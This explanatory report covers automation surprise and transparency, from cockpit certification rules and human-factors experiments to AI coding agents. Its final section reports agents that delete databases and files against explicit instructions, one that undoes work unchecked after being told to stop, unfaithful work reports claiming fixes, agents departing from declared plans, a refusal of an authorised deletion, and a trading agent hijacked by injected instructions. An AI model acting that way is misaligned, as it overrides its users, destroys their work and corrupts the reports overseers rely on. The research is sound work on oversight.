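Under US law (14 CFR 25.1302), cockpit equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" wherever this matters to the crew's tasks, and it must let the crew intervene appropriately. The rule dates from 2013. It was in force in August 2026, according to *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The Federal Register (2013) explains that a human factors working group had noted that design can contribute to crew errors, and wanted more explicit requirements.

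The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), comes close to asking for an intent display. It recommends that displays give pilots recognisable feedback on:

- what they have entered;
- what the system is doing;
- what it is trying to do;
- what it is going to do next;
- transitions between its states.

The FAA also says the design should be simple and crews should be able to tell when a mode has changed without their command. It recommends that the actions needed to engage or disengage an autopilot mode not depend on which mode is already active. The 737's altitude hold button, which does nothing on the glideslope, would probably not meet that recommendation. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but it is not mandatory, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply.

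The European regulator, EASA, had the same requirement earlier. The text of CS 25.1302, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, dates from 2007 and has nearly identical wording on predictable behaviour. EASA adds that manufacturers sometimes won approval for designs known to contribute to errors by arguing that training or procedures would reduce the risk. It now considers that argument often inappropriate.

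These rules apply when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new design or a modification, so they do not by themselves change the displays in aircraft already flying. The FAA also exempts systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as engine controllers, from the requirement for predictable behaviour. The 737 MAX accidents make that exemption seem harder to justify, because MCAS also ran without any command from the pilots.

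Neither rule specifies how many pilots must be able to predict what a system will do, or how far ahead. The FAA accepts that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crew errors are, or every sequence of events that may lead to them. It considers analysis alone insufficient for new ways of managing displays, and recommends that manufacturers try them with crews in a simulator or in flight.

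## Does showing operators more of the automation's plans help them?

The new MD-11 labels helped pilots predict their automation, but that experiment compared only two versions of one display. Researchers have made many more such comparisons outside the airline cockpit, with drones, ships, power stations and cars. They usually call what they vary "transparency", meaning how much a system shows of its actions, reasons and predicted results. In a typical experiment, people do the same task with displays that add this information level by level, and the researchers compare their accuracy, speed and workload.

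### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2014. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what a machine should show. According to *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, the levels are:

1. the system's current actions and plans;
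2. its reasoning;
3. its projection of future outcomes.

On the 737 at 29,000 feet, a display at the first level would have shown that the aircraft was going to stay at that altitude. The second level would have added the reason, that the computer still had the old cruise altitude. The third would have shown that, as a result, the aircraft would be too high to follow its planned descent.

The system's next action is part of its plan, so it belongs mainly to the first level. The third level covers the plan's predicted results. In many experiments, this level shows what would happen if the operator accepted a recommendation, not what the automation is about to do by itself.

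The same paper reports that operators consistently performed better with more transparent displays in experiments on two military systems. The developers were testing their own model, so results from other groups are a useful check.

### Choosing between two vehicles

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked 142 Australian students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The students compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, and adjusted these for conditions along the route, such as traffic. A computer recommended a vehicle on half the missions and was right 82.5% of the time.

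One group saw only the map and the basic figures. A second group also saw bars showing the computer's final scores for each vehicle, roughly the model's second level. A third group saw how the computer had calculated those scores, including which conditions it had counted and how much each would change the result. The researchers treated this as the third level.

| Measure | No extra information | Final scores | Scores and calculations |
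|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 |

The paper's abstract links more information to faster decisions, but although the third group decided faster than the second, both took longer on average than the students with no extra information. A few more seconds hardly matter to someone with a minute to decide, as these students had, but they would matter a great deal to a driver whose car had just stopped steering.

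When the computer made a recommendation, students with extra information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, compared with roughly 85%, as implied by the published averages, for those without it. When there was no recommendation, the information made no significant difference to accuracy. Showing the calculations as well as the final scores also made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did make decisions faster, probably because simple symbols let students check the computer's work at a glance.

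These are useful results about advice, but the task could not produce a typical automation surprise. The first of Woods and Sarter's three factors is that the automation acts by itself, and the computer in this task never did. The screen also showed the students everything they needed for the decision.

### Confidence in a wrong plan

An explanation can help an operator notice that a plan is wrong, but it can also make a wrong plan more convincing. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a similar task, in which the computer's advice was right 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the computer had either left out a condition on the route or miscalculated its effect.

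The fuller display contained evidence of both mistakes. If the computer had left out some traffic, the traffic symbol was missing from its graph, but a student had to notice this on a graph that otherwise looked complete. The graph also had a green border around whichever vehicle the computer rated higher, and a miscalculation could put the border around the wrong one.

The researchers separated two reasons why someone might accept more good advice. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations a person accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

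- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which rises when the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong;
- bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which becomes more negative when the person accepts more advice of both kinds.

In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised *H* from 88% to 92%. Bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The students were more inclined to agree with the computer but not detectably better at judging when it was wrong. Agreeing is usually correct when the computer is right four times out of five, but it does little to help students catch the computer's errors. A second experiment, with 88 students, again found no overall gain in accuracy, although decisions were faster.

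These results may be unusually discouraging, because when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their work on this task, greater transparency did improve accuracy, speed, workload and trust. They suggest that the first experiment gave students little chance to learn to read the fuller display because it switched displays between missions.

People's confidence is not a good substitute for measuring their accuracy. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitor up to 30 simulated aircraft from the ground and choose airports for those that had to divert. One version of the equipment showed how the computer had weighed each option. After a medical emergency, it might rank Cheyenne above the closer airport at Denver because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only three nautical miles from the runway.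 All six participants preferred this version and were more confident in their choices when using it (7.8 against 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9), but these ratings don't measure whether they chose better airports.

### Power stations and ships

Students doing an unfamiliar task may use a display differently from professionals. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers, protections and interlocks (devices that block an action until some condition is met) were doing to individual components. The crews performed better with these displays.

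In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and the crews could follow its work on dedicated displays, but transparency brought no such benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency that helps with a single controller will also help with automation that does a larger job.

It is not clear why the third result was different. It may be because a procedure has many steps and conditions, which makes its automation harder to summarise than a controller that opens or closes a valve. The separate displays might also have contributed, because operators have to look away from the plant to read them. Flight management systems are more like the procedure automation, since they carry out a long plan and switch modes along the way, so cockpit designers have more reason to be worried by the third result than reassured by the first two.

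The wider literature is more favourable. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found an overall trend towards a benefit. Transparency looked promising for situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised its work. They did not extend this conclusion to tasks in which people only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the kind of system, and how closely designers had integrated the new information into the main display. The variation with integration fits the suspicion about separate displays in the power station.

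Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, then took up the question for ships that avoid collisions automatically. In one experiment, 34 navigators supervised such a system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and van de Merwe recommends it as a prerequisite for safe supervision. Before the experiment, van de Merwe studied navigators at work to find out what they needed to know and developed the displays with five of them. That preparation may matter as much as the amount of information on the screen.

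### When explanations get in the way

A spoken explanation takes time to hear and can keep the operator from speaking. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) found this in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, in which 45 people played a fishing game with five drones. The game imitated the work of a tactical coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft, who has to listen to reports from several crew members while giving instructions. Three drones reported on the fish, and the player directed the other two by voice.

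The researchers varied how much the drones told the player. If a drone could not drop its line, for example, it would report one of the following:

| Transparency | Spoken report |
|---|---|
| Low | "Error" |
| Medium | "Error, Deployment" |
| High | "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" |

Players with the most transparent drones reported a significantly higher workload than those with the least transparent ones. They did not catch the right fish significantly more often or answer more questions about the state of the game correctly. Bond and colleagues think the long reports overloaded the players, who had to keep listening and wait for a gap before they could give a command.

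The extra detail may still have helped somewhat. Players at the high level caught no wrong fish, and those at the low level used more bait and hooks than the others. Each group had only 14 to 16 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It could detect large effects, such as the rise in average fishing performance from 39% to 57% when players could word their own commands.

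The result is evidence against long spoken reports more than against transparency in general. A line on a map can show a plan continuously, and an operator can ignore it until there is time to look. The drones' explanations also dealt mainly with what had just gone wrong. A player who knew that a drone was out of spotted bait could choose a better command but learned little about what the other drones would do next.

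### Few experiments measure prediction or surprise

Bhaskara, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed the effects of transparency on performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload. These are the usual measures, and none of them counts how often operators were surprised. Gegoff's and Tatasciore's teams did not measure surprise either. Tests of situation awareness may include questions about the future, but these are often not about the automation's next action.

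Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, came closer. They had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. A computer estimated the aviators' workload from the demands of the tasks. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the computer either took over a task or suggested doing so, depending on the condition. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, the computer likewise either returned the task or suggested returning it.

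In half of the runs, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds. An aviator could therefore watch the estimate approach the point where the automation would change, which pilots generally cannot do with the airspeed threshold in vertical navigation. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked questions that they scored from 0 to 1. These were the averages:

| Measure | No panel, automatic change | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, automatic change | Panel, aviator decides |
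|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting the near future | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel made projection worse and raised workload, and they recommend leaving such information off by default. But their own averages for projection are much higher with the panel. Their conclusion about workload rests mainly on two measures of task performance, and the averages for these are also better with the panel. The aviators rated their workload about the same with or without it. Either the averages or the conclusions must contain an error, so the recommendation is not a sound reason to withhold information.

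Even a reliable projection score would not show whether the panel helps operators predict what the automation will do. The researchers' example of a projection question was about something unrelated, the number of seconds until the next request for a workload rating. One of their questions about understanding was closer to mode awareness, because it was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round. The panel did not help operators answer the understanding questions, and their average scores on these were somewhat lower with it.

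Letting the aviators approve each change helped more clearly. Their average understanding was about 0.84 when they decided, compared with 0.64 when the computer switched by itself. Asking for consent turns an automatic switch, which is an indirect mode change, into one the operator has commanded. Each request takes some attention, though, and asking would be unsuitable for a protection that must act at once, such as the 737's switch to level change mode at low airspeed.

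The MD-11 experiment remains more direct evidence about prediction, but it did not measure surprise either.

### Warnings in partly automated cars

Partly automated cars can have the same mode problems as airliners, but their drivers have far less training. Often, one function steers the car to keep it in its lane while adaptive cruise control manages its speed. If the lane markings disappear, the steering function may switch off while the cruise control keeps the car moving. A driver who notices only that some automation is still on may not realise that nobody is steering.

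*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a richer display would help. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulator of such a car in three weekly sessions. One group's instrument panel showed only which functions were active. The other group also had a cloud symbol that grew and changed from yellow to red as the automation neared its limits, with a short message such as advice to slow down for a sharp bend. When a function switched off, the drivers heard descending notes, and the steering wheel jerked if they had to steer.

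This is an intent display of a kind, because it warns of a coming mode change and explains the cause. Its effects depended on the situation:

| Situation | Length of the message | Knowledge that the automation has a limit (0 to 10) | Control after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 seconds | 6.2 with the richer display, 4.3 without | No significant difference |
| Traffic jam | 8 seconds | 3.8 with the richer display, 2.0 without | No significant difference |
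| Dense fog | 3 seconds | No significant difference | About 0.3 metres from the lane centre with the richer display, 0.43 without |
| Missing lane markings | 3 seconds | No significant difference | No significant difference |

(The article's text assigns the two distances in fog to the wrong groups, but its table of results agrees with its conclusion.)

Drivers thus learned more where they had longer to read, but their driving did not improve there. It improved in fog, where they did not learn more. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers may have seen the cloud's colour and size from the corner of the eye while watching the road, but had to look down to read the messages. If so, a colour or shape may work better than words for prompting a quick response, while words may work better for teaching the rules.

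The richer display did not help drivers learn which function had switched off, and that determines whether they must steer, brake or do both. It also increased their workload (21.6 against 16.2 out of 60). Their trust in the automation grew more between the first and last sessions, but some of that trust may have been misplaced. Even with the richer display, drivers averaged only 3.8 out of 10 on the traffic jam question, so many still believed that the cruise control could brake for a vehicle at any speed.

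### Surprised by correct driving

As cars take over more of the driving, their occupants need to intervene less but can still be surprised. For *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove 20 people along a motorway route near Eindhoven in the Netherlands. The passengers sat in the back behind a partition, with a live picture of the road and a dummy steering wheel, and watched funny animal videos. A trained driver was hidden in front, but the passengers were asked to imagine that the car was driving itself.

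Passengers described being surprised even when the car had done nothing technically wrong. One could not understand why it braked hard with no vehicle ahead. Another expected it to overtake a slow car, but it stayed behind. These surprises often came when passengers were watching the road and had formed their own idea of what the car should do. Someone absorbed in the video might not notice a lane change. Passengers may therefore report fewer surprises because they have no expectations, rather than because they understand the car better.

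On one of the two trips, a wristband vibrated for a second just before certain manoeuvres. Passengers knew that it would signal some events, but not which ones, and the vibration was the same for every event. Some welcomed the chance to look up and get their bearings. One felt more distracted but also more confident. Another disliked "the constant report from the car", and a third passenger watched the road for most of the trip because they did not know when the next warning would come.

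A signal that something is about to happen gives the passenger only part of the answer to Wiener's question about what the automation will do next. The passenger still has to look up and work out what is coming. A message that named the manoeuvre and its reason, such as slowing for a speed camera, might have been less tiring, but Dong and colleagues did not test one. They also identified surprises from interviews after the drive and did not count them as they happened, so the study cannot show whether the vibration prevented any.

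### Information beforehand or on request

Designers can save operators some reading time during a task by explaining the system beforehand. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this with a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. When the instructions told people which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid used, they followed its advice more often and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation did not help. Instructions can make a short display easier to understand, although they cannot supply current values.

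Another way to reduce clutter is to show the details only when the operator asks for them. Tatasciore and colleagues let their students choose between the simple and the fuller display. The students chose the fuller one on 41% of missions, though about a fifth of the students never chose it. The students were no more accurate when they chose the display than when the researchers chose it for them. In the first experiment they also rated their workload higher when they chose, perhaps because they had one more decision to make.

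The students in that experiment asked for the fuller display mainly on missions they considered difficult, and not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. This limits how well a display that operators must request can prevent automation surprises, which tend to develop while everything seems normal. The 737 crew at 29,000 feet, for example, would have had no reason to ask for more detail.

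## Do people who use AI agents face the same problem?

A programmer may ask a coding agent to fix a bug, then turn to something else while the agent edits files, runs commands and publishes the changes. If the agent does something unexpected, the programmer is in much the same position as the crew who missed their descent. It is harder to say whether the surprise has the same causes, because researchers have only recently begun to collect cases.

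### Thirty episodes with coding agents

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied complaints about three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Users had posted them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes and compared what each user had relied on to limit the agent with what the software actually enforced:

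| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's permission settings for three days |
| The user treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list of old notes before the agent deleted any, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
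| The user did not know the agent or its software could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| The user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | An agent twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code), although the user had set a rule against it |

The demo mode resembles a cockpit mode that a pilot has forgotten or never knew about. It changed what the agent was allowed to do, and the product's diagnostic check reported no problem. Other users had the opposite problem. Codex refused to delete files they had told it to delete, even though they had given it full access and told it never to ask for approval. A hidden setting had overridden the visible one, and the only explanation on screen was that a policy had blocked the action.

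One of the 17 episodes follows nearly the same course as the 737's missed descent:

| | Claude Code user | 737 crew at 29,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The safety rules stored in a folder apply whenever the agent works there | The aircraft will start down at the descent point |
| Feedback | Nothing showed which of the agent's actions the rules covered | Nothing showed that an old altitude entry would delay the descent |
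| Action | The agent edited a file without loading the rules and put an invisible character in it | The aircraft stayed level |
| Discovery | Days later, when other software stopped treating the file as text | After the aircraft had passed the descent point |

The rules loaded only if the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. But the product's Auto Mode instructed the agent to prefer shell commands (text commands to the operating system), which did not load the rules. In Degani and colleagues' terms, the user had both a knowledge gap and a display gap. By the time the user noticed the damage, the bad file had spread to the backups, so restoring from a backup brought the fault back. Loading the rules might not have prevented this, because a language model may not follow rules it has read.

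Nine of the 30 users noticed the problem while the agent was acting, and five noticed it afterwards but before it had further effects. The other 16 noticed it only after it had caused damage. No report described anyone noticing it before the action began.

Yan's selection of cases largely explains that last result. To be included, an episode had to involve an agent's action, or a change in its controls, that had real consequences. In addition, either the agent had apparently crossed a limit or the user had tried and failed to stop it or recover. These criteria exclude a user who read a proposed command, saw that it would delete the wrong folder and refused permission. Unlike simulator studies of pilots, the study therefore cannot show how often people catch problems in advance.

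Yan also chose well-documented cases, reading mainly the complaints that a script had ranked highest out of 1,161. One person did all the classification, and a planned consistency check never took place. In 12 episodes, the only evidence for the cause is the user's own account. In 14 others, someone reproduced the problem or ran a controlled comparison. In the remaining four, the source code or a maintainer confirmed the cause. These episodes are good evidence that the faults exist, but they do not show how common the faults are.

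### Why incident counts are not rates

A much larger collection has the same limitation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 overlapping types. One type, "limited visibility", covers cases in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, what it had done or what it planned to do next, which are nearly the same as Wiener's questions.

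They found limited visibility in 38 incidents. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, an attacker got into the control page of an agent that traded cryptocurrency and gave the agent deceptive instructions. Nobody saw the instructions in the queue until the agent had sent away about $106,200.

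The 38 incidents are about 5% of the collection, but that figure isn't a reliable estimate of the share of failures caused by poor visibility. News reports often leave out what the user could see on the screen, so some of the other incidents may have involved the same problem. The search also missed relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 in all.

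The collection also can't show how often agents surprise their users, because nobody recorded how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The databases depend on public reports, which probably over-represent severe harm and consumer products, and rarely include failures that companies caught internally.

Comparisons within the collection can mislead too. Limited visibility appears in 8% of the incidents in which the agent led the work and 4% of those in which a person took part in every step. This difference may not mean that autonomy makes agents harder to follow, because the more autonomous agents are mostly newer and journalists may report on them differently. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences.

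Individual incidents are still useful for judging remedies. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. A live display of the deletion would have given the company almost no time to react, but a preview of the command might have given it enough. Stopping an agent can also cause a new surprise. One user in Yan's study typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work.

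### How an agent differs from an autopilot

Javaux could write out 44 rules for four of the 737's modes, but nobody can do the same for an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so it is impossible to list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Even a diligent user therefore can't learn all the rules from a manual.

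A user can also remember exactly what they told an AI agent and still not know whether it will comply. The 737's altitude hold button surprises pilots because it does nothing on the glideslope, but it behaves the same way every time. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent treats a typed prohibition as one request to weigh against others. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database although the business's founder had told it to make no changes.

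Agents also change their plans as they work. A flight management system follows fixed rules, whereas an agent may write a plan, find that a file is missing or a test fails, and try something else. This makes agents useful for open-ended tasks, but a prediction based on an agent's initial plan may be wrong ten minutes later.

Pilots train for a particular aircraft, while most people who use agents receive no comparable training. But a lack of technical skill does not fully explain the problem, because the people in Yan's study were mostly experienced developers, and many still could not tell which limits the software enforced.

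An agent's feedback may also be false. Pilots can normally rely on their flight mode annunciator, but a coding agent writes its own account of its work. This account becomes the main evidence developers have of what the agent changed, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed how a program set up its database, but the new code discarded every database command.

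Norman wanted automation that would speak up like a first officer. Language models make this much easier than it was in 1989, but an agent that wrongly reports that a repair is finished may be worse than a silent one, because the user has less reason to check. The user may overlook the false report if the program appears to work, just as nearly all the 747 pilots overlooked the false mode labels.

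### What carries over from the cockpit

All three of Woods and Sarter's factors apply to AI agents, which act without an immediate command, are hard to understand fully, and often give weak feedback. The difficulty of understanding the system is probably more serious with agents than in a cockpit, because agents have no complete set of rules to learn.

However, an agent also includes ordinary software around the language model, which controls which files the model may open, which commands need approval and when a scheduled task runs. This software does have modes and fixed rules, and many of Yan's 17 episodes with unclear controls arose in it. An engineer could list the permission settings and search for two states that look alike to the user but allow different actions, as Rushby did with autopilots. The engineer could find the hidden setting that blocked deletions this way, but couldn't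 predict which files the model would try to delete.

The distinction between available and observable data also applies to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent produces a long record of reasoning, commands and results faster than people can review it. Evidence of a mistake may be in that record, much as the turned control wheel was in plain view of the 747's captain.

An agent's requests for permission could lead users to check what it is doing, but people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. It resembles complacency in the cockpit, except that the user is answering constant requests instead of watching a quiet system.

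### Students who wanted a preview

Users would need less vigilance during the work if they saw the plan beforehand. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found demand for this among 20 computer science students who tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one of five tasks, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing them first. All 20 mentioned this when asked what had been most confusing or risky, and 18 wanted a preview.

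Another task produced a clearer automation surprise. OpenClaw drew up a useful two-day schedule but also saved a file without telling anyone, which surprised eight of the students.

Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email "delegation regret". In their account, someone who experiences an automation surprise is confused about what the system did or why, whereas someone with delegation regret understands the action and may think it was done well, but would not have authorised it. The two can overlap, since a student who expected the agent to pause before sending was also surprised. But one student admitted telling the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a review. That student objected to the lack of a final check, and predicting the agent's behaviour better would not have resolved the objection.

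Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, more than asked for any other safeguard. Pochampally and colleagues propose previews for actions that the user cannot undo or that other people will see. For less serious actions, they suggest a running log of the files the agent opens or changes, so the user does not have to approve each action. They did not test either idea.

### Plans that users can edit

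*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary programs by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Plover displays its plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit before and during the work. Revisions change only the steps that have not been completed. An activity log describes each action in a few words, with technical details available on request. If Plover repeats the same actions while the screen stays the same, it halts, marks the step as failed and proposes another, so the user can see that the plan has changed and why.

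In a test, Plover working alone failed to finish 26 of 38 difficult computer tasks. Venkatesan then repeated those 26 tasks and stepped in when needed, correcting the plan, typing a sentence of advice or marking the right spot on a screenshot. This improved the result on 23 tasks, 17 of which became complete successes. Venkatesan intervened about twice per task on average.

The researchers describe this as an upper bound, since Venkatesan knew the system far better than an ordinary user would. Some tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help. The researchers had chosen all 38 tasks because an earlier agent had failed at them, yet Plover completed 12 on its own. Repeating the 26 failed tasks without interventions would have shown how much the editable plan contributed.

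Before this test, six people had tried an early version of the system. Although they could read and edit the agent's plans, they repeatedly struggled to understand what it was about to do.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that was tested with ordinary users. Pista shows an overview of its plan, then pauses after each important change to show the user an explanation, the formula and the affected cells. An edit that affects later steps creates a new branch of the plan, so the user can compare both versions.

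Sixteen people each completed one task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them:

| Measure | Pista | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in the user's explanation of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Average length of a prompt | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |

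People wrote much shorter prompts with Pista and gave significantly fuller explanations afterwards, but their spreadsheets were about equally good. Their explanations may have been fuller partly because they remembered the ones Pista had just shown them. The researchers also report that users trusted Pista more. One user "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work, which could be a disadvantage when it makes a mistake. Like many transparency experiments, this one measured what people understood afterwards, not whether they could predict the next step.

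### Does the agent follow its own plan?

A plan preview is useful as an intent display only if the agent then roughly follows the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three language models on websites, programming problems and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time. It could see the plan but was not forced to follow it. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

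Between 12% and 68% of runs met this standard, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 22% to 45%, for three of the four sets, but the detailed results for those sets go as low as 12%. Agents were much less likely to keep to long plans than short ones. On one set of web tasks, a model followed 73% of its shortest plans but 10% of those with eight to ten steps.

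Some decline is unavoidable. If an agent had a 90% chance of carrying out each step as planned, it would complete a three-step plan 73% of the time (0.9³) and a nine-step plan 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The observed fall to 10% suggests that long plans have further problems, perhaps because the tasks are harder or early results make later steps unsuitable.

This test is strict, because an agent that skips an unnecessary step fails it even though the user might not mind. The researchers tested openly available models, and the strongest commercial agents may do better. Still, a user who expects an agent to carry out every step of a long plan will often be wrong.

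Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, looked at a different case, in which people write the plan and give it to the agent. They analysed 21,120 runs by a coding agent using four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. They scored each run on three quantities:

- *C* is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
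- *O* is the share of the planned phases that it began in the right relative order.
- *F* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or added.

The overall score is the cube root of *C* × *O* × *F*. If an agent finds the code, changes it and stops, it has carried out two of the four phases in the right order, so *C* = ½ and *O* = ½. It added nothing, so *F* = 1, and its score is about 0.63. The agent has left out all the testing, which could be what the user was counting on, yet its score may look like partial success.

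How closely agents followed the plan varied with the model and the difficulty of the problem. One model usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, while another mostly kept the right order but added phases of its own. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. A plan may therefore be the least reliable guide to what an agent will do on difficult work, when the user most needs to know. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped it fix more bugs.

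Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The developers described in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) were more cautious. They focused most of their supervision on the plan, and kept it visible throughout the work because they did not rely on the agent to remember it. *Waypoint* (2026), about planning with coding agents, also warns that an agent may not follow a plan faithfully.

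Designers can make a plan more reliable by having ordinary software control the order of the steps. When Oota and colleagues did this, the completion rate rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on programming problems. But the method that worked best on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the best result, which would not be acceptable if a step sent an email. Fixing the order also doesn't determine how the model carries out each step, so it may delete the wrong files even when the plan correctly lists "clean up old files".

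### How well do people predict what an agent will do?

There is little direct evidence on whether people who use AI agents face the same problem. Five of the eight people in an early study for Pista hesitated to edit a step because they could not predict how the change would affect later steps. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a developer said that people "don't always know in advance" how much help an agent will need. These comments show that users find prediction difficult, but not how often their predictions are wrong.

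The students who used OpenClaw rated how well they had understood, before it acted, what it would do. The average ratings ranged from 3.2 out of 5 for the email to 4.0 for finding a date in a folder of files, but the five tasks did not differ significantly. These ratings may be too high, since the students gave them after seeing what had happened and, like some of Sarter and Woods's pilots, may have been unaware of gaps in their knowledge.

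None of these studies had users write down a prediction of an agent's next action and then checked it. Feary and colleagues ran a similar test with MD-11 pilots, who had to predict the next reading on their annunciator. Because an agent may have many reasonable next steps, an equivalent test for agents would have to accept broader predictions, such as which files the agent will change or whether it will ask before sending a message.

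### Designing for joint work

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for machines that share a task with people. The researchers derived the rules from 120 articles and revised them after two groups of designers and human factors specialists used them to evaluate real products.

One rule is to show current information alongside past values and expectations about the future. Another is to arrange information so that unexpected events look different from expected ones. A coding agent's log could follow both by placing each action beside the step of the plan it belongs to and marking any file that isn't in the plan. The user could then spot departures without reading every command. For complex and uncertain situations, Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend displays that are always present, rather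 than ones that appear only under certain conditions, as approval requests do.

The specialists' comments helped make the rules clearer and more practical, but they are not evidence that products that follow the rules surprise people less often. Yan's recommendations are also untested. They include showing where each permission applies and, after a stop, which actions the agent completed and which it cancelled.

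Woods has proposed "What's Next" diagrams, which would track what several software agents are going to do, given what else is happening. As of December 2025, there were custom examples but no tools for producing the diagrams on a large scale. A diagram based only on AI agents' stated plans would repeat the errors in those plans, so it would also have to show when an agent had departed from its plan.
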